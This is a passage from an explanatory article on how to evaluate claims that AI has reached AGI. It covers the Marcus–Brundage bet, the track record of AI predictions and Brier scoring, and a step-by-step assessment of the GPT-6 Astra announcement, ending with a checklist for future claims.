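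At these stakes, the bet is worth taking for Brundage only if he thinks he has more than a 20,000/22,000 (about 91%) chance of winning. But the money is a weaker sign of confidence than it looks, because each man has promised to donate his own amount whoever wins, and the result only decides who chooses the charity.

The tasks exclude robotics. Some tailoring of the AI for each task is allowed, but not ten completely separate systems. Each task should use no more than about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A panel that both men accept will decide, and may take months to do so.

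On 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of the ten tasks. The table compares them with the evidence up to early December.

| Task | Evidence | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a new mainstream film, follow the twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters | Models can take in video, but scores on hard video tests have varied widely | Open |
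| Read new novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | A whole novel fits in a modern context window | Plausible |
| Write engaging biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* length and quality, without invented facts | Models still invent facts | Open |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 | Close |
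| Write cogent, persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Software can look up every citation, but persuasiveness needs a judge | Plausible |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert | Week-long software tasks, but not reliably | Open |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | No comparable work | Far off |
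| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | No comparable work | Far off |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Proofs of famous open problems | Arguable |
| Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check | Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups | Probably met |

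**Converting proofs.** Marcus's statement was out of date almost immediately. On 4 September, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that an internal Anthropic model had converted a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which software checks every step. The work covered thousands of pages of mathematics, took 11 days and produced more than 13.4 million lines of code. Buzzard, who has £1 million and five years to formalise a newer proof of the same theorem, ran the checks himself, and the proof passed. In October, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of AI agents had done the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, in 24 days. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

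These are much longer than an ordinary research paper, but the companies chose them, and the bet requires "arbitrary" ones. Marcus and Brundage later clarified that a system must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers may rely only on theorems and definitions already in formal libraries or available through a limited amount of further reading. A system with a 95% chance of converting each paper would pass only 36% of the time.

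The clarification still makes the task much easier, because the libraries have large gaps. In August, Xena's *The Annals Challenge* reported that Buzzard's team had formalised the statements, let alone the proofs, of only about 20% of the papers published since 2020 in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Cost could also matter, since Buzzard wonders whether Anthropic spent more than his £1 million, but formalising 20 ordinary papers should cost far less than formalising Fermat's Last Theorem.

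**Discoveries.** On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI classed 63% as full solutions, and that at least three results are of the kind that could win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14. The computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, which is within the bet's limit. The bet's condition about human involvement is harder to check, because OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results.

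The same issue arises with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude, and checkers confirmed the Lean version in under 48 hours. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that the Clay Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided who should get the money. The bet's judges would have to decide how much of the work was Alpöge's, and whether mathematics, which has no Nobel Prize, counts as science. It is hard to think of a mathematical result that would satisfy them if a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by AI alone did not.

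**Games.** Astra's ARC-AGI-3 runs were well within the bet's cost limit, but those games are small and turn-based. The bet covers "almost any new video game", which includes fast three-dimensional ones.

**Books and screenplays.** AI is weakest here. *hurtling through 2026*, an August check on a set of written predictions, used a lower standard than a Pulitzer Prize. It asked two AI models whether AI could yet produce a text adventure with ten hours of play as good as *Counterfeit Monkey*, a well-regarded example. Both answered that it clearly could not.

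Brundage wins only if AI succeeds at eight of the ten tasks. If the judges reject the books and the screenplays, AI has to succeed at all the others, including Nobel-calibre discovery. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. AI's progress in mathematics has since improved Brundage's chances, but the two literary tasks still make Marcus the favourite. Marcus could win even if AI is far better than most people at most of the tasks, because very few people could do eight of them.

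### Leaving the decision to judges

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Andrew Ng (2026) proposed the Turing-AGI Test, which relies less on a fixed list. A judge designs several days of work for an AI system or a skilled professional. Each gets a computer with internet access, a browser and software such as Zoom. The judge might train them as call-centre operators, have them take calls, and give feedback as they go. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human.

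Ng wanted to replace both the original Turing test and fixed benchmarks. In the Loebner Prize, a competition based on Turing's idea, programs fooled judges partly by imitating human typing errors. That is also a reason to distrust the conversation condition in Metaculus's weak question. Developers tune their models to fixed benchmarks, at least indirectly, but they would find it much harder to prepare for a job that the judge reveals only on the day.

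Ng's proposal is closer to what employers care about than a puzzle game is, and it tests whether a system learns from training and correction. But Ng doesn't specify how many jobs a system must pass, and success in a call centre alone wouldn't show general ability. To support that broader claim, the organisers would need to draw perhaps 50 jobs at random, hire professionals to do each one, and announce the pass mark beforehand.

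OpenAI and Microsoft did not publish their criteria for AGI. When OpenAI announced in October 2025 that an expert panel would verify AGI, it named neither the panel's members nor a test. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

In February 2026, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) described its remaining payments as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and mentioned neither AGI nor the panel. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, and The Verge both conclude that the clause is no longer in force. That is a reasonable inference from the wording, and it means the panel is unlikely to rule on Astra.

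### Early predictions and how people counted them

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, thought ten people could make a significant advance in one summer. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning chess champion in a match in 1997. In 1965, Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

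Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Three years later, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky said the magazine had misquoted him.

People remember these predictions because eminent researchers made them and they failed. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases, including Dartmouth. Case studies like these can show how forecasters go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

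Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a larger collection of 257 predictions that two researchers had gathered through a systematic literature search. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or a forecast that Armstrong could reduce to one. About a third of those dates fell 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. The study found no support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths.

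Its best-known finding was that experts' dates looked the same as non-experts'. That result came from a spreadsheet error, as Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had misread a column about how each person reached a prediction as a column about whether the person was an expert. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil, had therefore counted as both. Armstrong then compared actual groups:

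| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but AGI researchers seem to expect success earlier than the other groups do. This may be because they know more, or because people who expect early success are more likely to choose that work.

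The database also contains 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, all of which had failed. Until human-level AI arrives, every prediction that comes due must fail, whether AI is five years away or 500. The failures show that those 15 people were wrong, but they don't provide an error rate for predictions about 2030.

Published predictions also do not represent what researchers thought. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found that people who make public statements give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. In the early 1970s, the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. Most of the computer scientists he asked did not expect human-level AI by 2014, which made his survey a much better guide than the prediction in *Life*.

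Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady work, which people forecast fairly well, from progress that needs a new insight. To show how unpredictable insight is, they asked how anyone could estimate when the Riemann hypothesis would be solved; a mathematician and an AI system proved it fourteen years later.

### Recent hits and misses

The following nine cases are also a selection. Five come from AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks what it calls the "loudest" predictions about AI. The other four are included because they were too sceptical or came true, and the Ledger's choice of cases makes such predictions easy to overlook.

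| Who and when | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will outperform radiologists within five years | Missed, according to the Ledger |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI will be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Missed, according to the Ledger |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Missed |
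| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2021 | At least a 16% chance of AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI won gold in 2025 |
| Sam Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will probably bring systems that can reach new insights | Came true, at least in mathematics |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Failed within about a year |
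| Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022 | At most one of several AI milestones will occur before 2026 | Both conceded in 2023 |
| François Chollet, 2026 | A frontier model will saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year | It took six months |

Barnett, who wrote Metaculus's general AI question, and Besiroglu had offered an even-odds bet to people who expected AGI soon. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists the milestones, among them scores above 80% on every subject of a broad exam and above 90% on a set of hard mathematics problems. Like LeCun, they had made a prediction specific enough for others to prove wrong, and they conceded more than two years before the deadline.

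By September 2026, the Ledger had settled five of its 11 cases and counted only Yudkowsky's as a hit. That 20% hit rate is not a base rate for AI predictions, because highly publicized predictions tend to be extreme. The Ledger's grading is also open to question. Hinton spoke of how well AI would perform, but the Ledger graded him on whether the number of radiologists had fallen. The number rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, which shows that hospitals still wanted radiologists but not whether radiologists or AI read scans better. Altman's prediction cannot be proved wrong, because he said only that agents "may" join the workforce.

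Musk's record is easier to judge. Marcus points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that Musk's August 2026 prediction is essentially his April 2024 one with the date moved from 2025 to 2027. Marcus says he offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times and got no reply. Wadhwa and Marcus had earlier offered him a $500,000 bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022). The failed forecast is a good reason to trust Musk's dates less, but it is weaker evidence about AI in 2027, because AI's progress does not depend on his record.

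### Scoring probabilities with the Brier score

Calling Yudkowsky's forecast a hit hides something important, which is that he never said gold was likely. He gave it at least 16%, and Paul Christiano, the researcher he was arguing with, gave it 8%. If the only choices are "right" and "wrong", both men expected the wrong outcome. The Brier score measures how wrong each of them was. For n questions,

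Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here p is the probability a forecaster gave to an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. AI won gold, so Yudkowsky's score, taking his figure as exactly 16%, is (0.16 − 1)² ≈ 0.71. Christiano's is (0.08 − 1)² ≈ 0.85. Both scores are bad, though Yudkowsky's is somewhat better. If AI had failed, they would have scored about 0.03 and 0.01.

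A forecaster's score on one question is little evidence of skill, so the score becomes useful only over many questions. For example, Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* proposed comparing AI with human forecasters by their average Brier scores on all of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions.

Forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by stating the probability they really believe. Suppose a forecaster correctly thinks an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 100% to sound confident, it rises to 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30. If she says 50% to be cautious, it rises to 0.25.

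A slogan can't be scored this way because it doesn't state a probability. Altman told an interviewer in September 2026 that he had not expected a short path to superintelligence a year earlier, and added, "Now I think it may happen." He could have meant 5% or 90%. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, by contrast, gave probabilities ranging from 35% to 65% that AI matching top experts at virtually everything would arrive by the end of 2027. If it does, the forecaster who said 65% will score 0.12 and the one who said 35% will score 0.42. If it doesn't, those scores will be reversed.

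## Testing one announcement step by step: the GPT-6 Astra claim

The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI came without a definition, a threshold or a probability, so anyone assessing it has to supply them. A workable order is to specify the system and the definition, list what the definition requires, find the best evidence for each requirement, and only then estimate a probability. The same steps work for later models.

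### Fixing the system and the definition

The system being tested is GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, not OpenAI's stronger internal model or GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November. OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

Results also depend on the settings used. ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, and its two best-known findings come from different levels. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 at the "high" setting. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels at the "max" setting, where it scored 98.6%. The difference in scores is trivial here, but combining the best figure from each setting describes a system that nobody ran. In a third setup, Astra could also write and run code, and it built tools such as a maze solver.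 ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no code interpreter.

Scores also need a date, because companies can revise them after publication. The day after the launch, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had raised some of Astra's published figures and was still changing others.

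The definition is harder to pin down. Huxiu reports that when a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission-level or spiritual concept. Since nobody can test a spiritual concept, the definition in OpenAI's charter is a fair substitute. The company wrote it years before it had Astra to promote.

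The charter's wording still has gaps, which an assessor could fill like this:

- "Most economically valuable work" means occupations that together earned more than half of all US wages in 2022.
- "Outperform" means that experts who don't know whose work they are judging prefer the system's, at no greater cost.
- "Highly autonomous" means that nobody corrects the work before it is finished.

Someone else could fill them differently, but should do so before looking at the results.

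### What the charter requires and what is missing

| Requirement | Best evidence on Astra | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Better work than professionals on well-defined tasks | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench | Scores from professionals on the same tasks |
| No correction needed, however long the project | Software tasks of about a working week, with 50% success | Projects of that length in law, sales or design |
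| Improvement on the job | Written notes that carry over between context windows | A trial lasting months |
| Enough occupations to cover half of all wages | High scores in mathematics and software | A random sample of occupations |

The right-hand column matters most. Every row has a gap, and an assessor can't count an untested requirement as either met or failed.

On 10 September, the AGI Society did a broader version of this exercise, comparing Astra with tests of general intelligence researchers have proposed since Turing's imitation game of 1950. It noted that none of these tests is generally accepted.

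Most of Astra's direct results were on recent benchmarks. The society also lists 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests a model's work in a computer's command line, and 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. ARC Prize ran the ARC-AGI-3 test itself, while most of the other figures come from OpenAI.

For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the society relied on evidence from earlier GPT models. That is reasonable for a first guess because a new model usually keeps its predecessors' abilities, but it can lose some. For example, training an assistant to be open about being an AI may make it worse at passing for a person, which the imitation game requires.

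A system passes the Lovelace test if it originates something that its designers can't explain from its design. This makes sense for a program that people wrote line by line. But the designers of a large neural network can't fully explain most of what it produces, including its mistakes, so a bad poem might pass. Running this test on Astra would add little to the assessment.

The society found no direct evaluation of Astra on other proposed dimensions. Several of the proposals it reviewed involve physical action. One is the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee (Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*). Astra would probably struggle, since no model in the RoboColosseum trials succeeded at more than 13% of unrehearsed tasks in any category.

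### The Navier–Stokes result and the error of pooling systems

The most impressive result of that week is missing from the table because Astra did not produce it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". About 10,000 copies worked at once and reached the solution about 88 hours after the first agents started. They showed that a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can make its speed grow without limit in a finite time, so the equations break down. Astra then took 17 hours to convert the proof into Lean and check it.

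Those 17 hours show that Astra can formalise very difficult mathematics, but the discovery is not evidence about Astra. Counting it in Astra's favour is a pooling error, or judging one system by the combined achievements of several. Suppose a definition has three requirements. System A meets the first and second, B meets the second and third, and C meets the first and third. Together they meet every requirement, but no single system meets the definition.

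Astra's result and the internal model's should be judged separately, even though one company built both models and announced both results within a week. Brockman left open whether the first AGI was Astra or the model after it. But if the internal model is the better candidate, the claim should be about that model, which outsiders can't use.

Combining results from different systems would be the same mistake when judging the ten-task bet between Marcus and Brundage, which rules out a separate system for each task. An internal Anthropic model formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, while Astra got the near-perfect scores on puzzle games.

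Pooled evidence is fine for other questions. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that at least one AI system can solve a famous open problem, and it supports the claim that models stronger than Astra are coming, since one already existed. Even for these questions, an assessor should say whether "the system" means one model or 10,000 copies directed by people. OpenAI's staff moved agents between problems and passed useful ideas between groups. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that the mathematicians who coordinated the work did not contribute as subject experts, and that computing and electricity cost an estimated $10 million or more.

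As of early December, the proof stands and the prize is undecided. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". On 4 December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) said the institute was still following how mathematicians' understanding of the work develops, and defended an "unhurried" evaluation. The rules require publication in a refereed journal or similar, a wait of at least two years, and then broad acceptance (Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?*). The prize cannot be awarded before late 2028, however sound the proof is. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim it.

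Credit for the discovery is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on related problems, partly using OpenAI's Codex. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes Buckmaster as saying that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on their sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. The dispute affects how much of the discovery to credit to the internal model, but not the assessment of Astra.

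### Updating on a declaration and a test

When a reader is weighing both an announcement and a test result, Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds. A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Each new piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The reader multiplies the first number in the odds by this ratio. The numbers below are invented.

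| Step | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | – | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| The company declares AGI | 4 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| The system passes an independent test | 5 | 20 to 19 | 51% |

Two pieces of evidence have raised the estimate tenfold, so both ratios deserve a closer look.

A ratio of four is generous for a declaration by someone with something to sell. Huang had already declared AGI in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived*, so his ratio should be close to one. Brockman's should be somewhat higher, but The Next Web (2026) notes that OpenAI's official account did not use the term AGI at launch. A company confident of the claim would be more likely to put it in writing, so the omission is slight evidence against it.

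A test ratio of five could mean that a true AGI would pass 90% of the time and a system that falls short would pass 18% of the time. If the developer trained the system on thousands of similar puzzles, a system that falls short might instead pass 75% of the time. The ratio then drops to 0.90/0.75, or 1.2, and a pass raises the estimate from 17% to only 20%. The score looks the same in both cases. A reader who thinks there is an even chance that the developer trained the system this way should average the two pass rates for a system that falls short, 18% and 75%, which gives 46.5%. The ratio is then about 1.9, and the estimate rises to 29%.

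We don't know how heavily OpenAI targeted ARC-AGI-3. Live Science reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism doesn't fit ARC-AGI-3 very well, because Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which gave it almost no instructions. Training on similar games is a more serious possibility. The best protection against this is a task that nobody can prepare for, like those in the Turing-AGI Test that Andrew Ng proposed in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*.

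Another weakness of the table is that multiplying the ratios treats the declaration and the test as separate evidence, but Brockman had seen the scores. On launch day he posted that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated" (ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*). If a speaker declares AGI *because* of a test result, the declaration adds nothing to the result. Only the test's ratio of five then applies, and the estimate ends at odds of 5 to 19, or 21%, even if the developer never targeted the test.

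### Combining the stages that remain

If Astra does not meet the definition, the next question is when a successor will. Suppose three requirements remain, and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance of being met by the end of 2028. The chance that all three are met by then is about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) if they are independent, but 60% if either all of them are met or none are.

The true probability is probably somewhere in between, because more computing power or a better training method would help with all the requirements. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each requirement has a 90% chance of being met if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. Each still has a 60% chance overall, but the chance of meeting all three is the average of 0.9³ and 0.3³, or about 38%.

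The timeline also depends on whether developers can work on the stages at the same time. Suppose each of three stages takes either one year or three, with equal probability. If developers work on all three in parallel, they will finish within three years. If each stage can start only when the previous one is finished, the times add up, and the chance of finishing is one in eight within three years and one in two within five.

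Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake with sequences. If the third stage can't happen without the first two, a 60% chance of completing the third by 2028 is also the chance of completing all three by then. Multiplying it by the probabilities of the first two stages counts the same obstacles twice. To multiply correctly, the forecaster has to estimate how likely the second stage is if the first has succeeded, and how likely the third is if both have, each in the time that would be left.

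Splitting a path into many steps can push an estimate too low for a similar reason. If a forecaster divides each of the three independent 60% requirements into three smaller steps, each small step needs a probability of about 84% to keep the total at 22%. A cautious forecaster who rounds that down to 80% gets 0.8⁹, or 13%, despite having learned nothing new about AI. People are often reluctant to give any step 95% or more, so the more steps they list, the lower the product.

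A list of steps can also leave out other routes, which makes the estimate too low. Developers may find a way around a step that looked essential, as V-JEPA 2's developers did when they built a model of the physical world from video without starting from text. If the list omits a real obstacle, the estimate will be too high. A useful check is to estimate the probability of the whole path directly, compare it with the product of the steps' probabilities, and look for the reason if the two differ by much.

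### Verdicts under five definitions

The percentages in this table are rough judgements about Astra as released, not the output of a formula.

| Definition | Verdict | Chance that Astra qualifies | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will attempt almost any task, at any level of skill | Yes | Nearly 100% | Very little |
| "Competent" on *Levels of AGI* | Undecided | 20–60%, depending on the tasks | Comparison with skilled adults on randomly chosen tasks |
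| OpenAI's charter, with the gaps filled as above | Not on present evidence | Under 5% | Wins over professionals in a random sample of occupations |
| Full marks on ten mental abilities | Almost certainly not | Under 2% | A published profile without a serious gap |
| Can learn any human skill as efficiently as people do | No | Under 1% | Fast learning of practical skills, including physical ones |

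The first definition requires only generality, which the models of 2023 already had, so AGI in that sense did not arrive with Astra in September. Of the serious definitions, the second is the most favourable to the claim. Astra is probably better than the median skilled adult at a great deal of mathematics, programming and writing, but it may well be worse at editing film or running a shop for a year, and nobody has settled which tasks count.

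One result relevant to the charter comes from a successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which did not meet the standard that Epoch AI sets for its own employees. Successors are usually stronger, so this failure suggests that GPT-6 Astra would also fall short, while a success would have been weaker evidence about the older model. But Epoch AI is only one employer, and a model could fail its standard and still outperform humans at most work, which is what the charter requires.

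Hendrycks and colleagues built the profile of ten mental abilities, and a system gets full marks only if it has no weak area. GPT-5 scored 57%, so Astra would have had to close every gap within about a year. The last definition is ARC Prize's own. Astra meets it for one family of games, but it failed all 11 attempts to insert plugs, a task most people can learn in seconds.

Others have judged the claim more favourably. Forrester published a description of "competent AGI" 13 months earlier and holds that Astra fits it. Setting the description in advance is good practice, but this one covers work "within a specific domain under close supervision", which is close to the opposite of general and autonomous. The day after the launch, Bauschard (2026) considered six meanings of AGI in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* and settled on "proto-AGI". He found no proof that Astra outperforms people at most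 paid work, is capable of open-ended invention or has human-level ability across ordinary life. That is a sensible reading of the evidence, although "proto-AGI" has no threshold either.

Huxiu argues that the disagreement proves AGI has not arrived, since a true AGI would end it. This argument holds for the strictest definitions, because a machine that matched people at everything would satisfy all the performance-based definitions, and Astra plainly doesn't. But the argument doesn't show that Astra fails the looser definitions.

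### A checklist for the next announcement

1. Which model, version, settings and tools does the claim cover, and can outsiders use them?
2. Which definition and threshold apply, and did anyone write them down before seeing the results?
3. What does the definition require, and which requirements are untested?
4. Did this system produce every result, or do some belong to other models?
5. Who ran each test, and could the developer have prepared for it?
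6. How likely was the same announcement if the claim is false?
7. If the claim is about the future, do the stages share causes, and does their combined probability agree with a direct estimate?
8. Which specific result would change the verdict?

Three months after the announcement, ask:

- Have outsiders reproduced the main results with the version that customers can use?
- Has the company revised any of its figures?
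- How did the system do on tests that appeared after its release?

For Astra, that date was 3 December 2026. By then, ARC Prize had confirmed the puzzle result, and new robot tests had produced mixed results. OpenAI had also revised five of its figures, as Constantin reported.

Twelve months after the announcement, which for Astra will be 3 September 2027, ask:

- Which jobs does the system do without anyone correcting its work, and what do customers pay for them?
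- Has it improved at any of those jobs without a new training run?
- Does the speaker still date AGI to this model, or to a later one?
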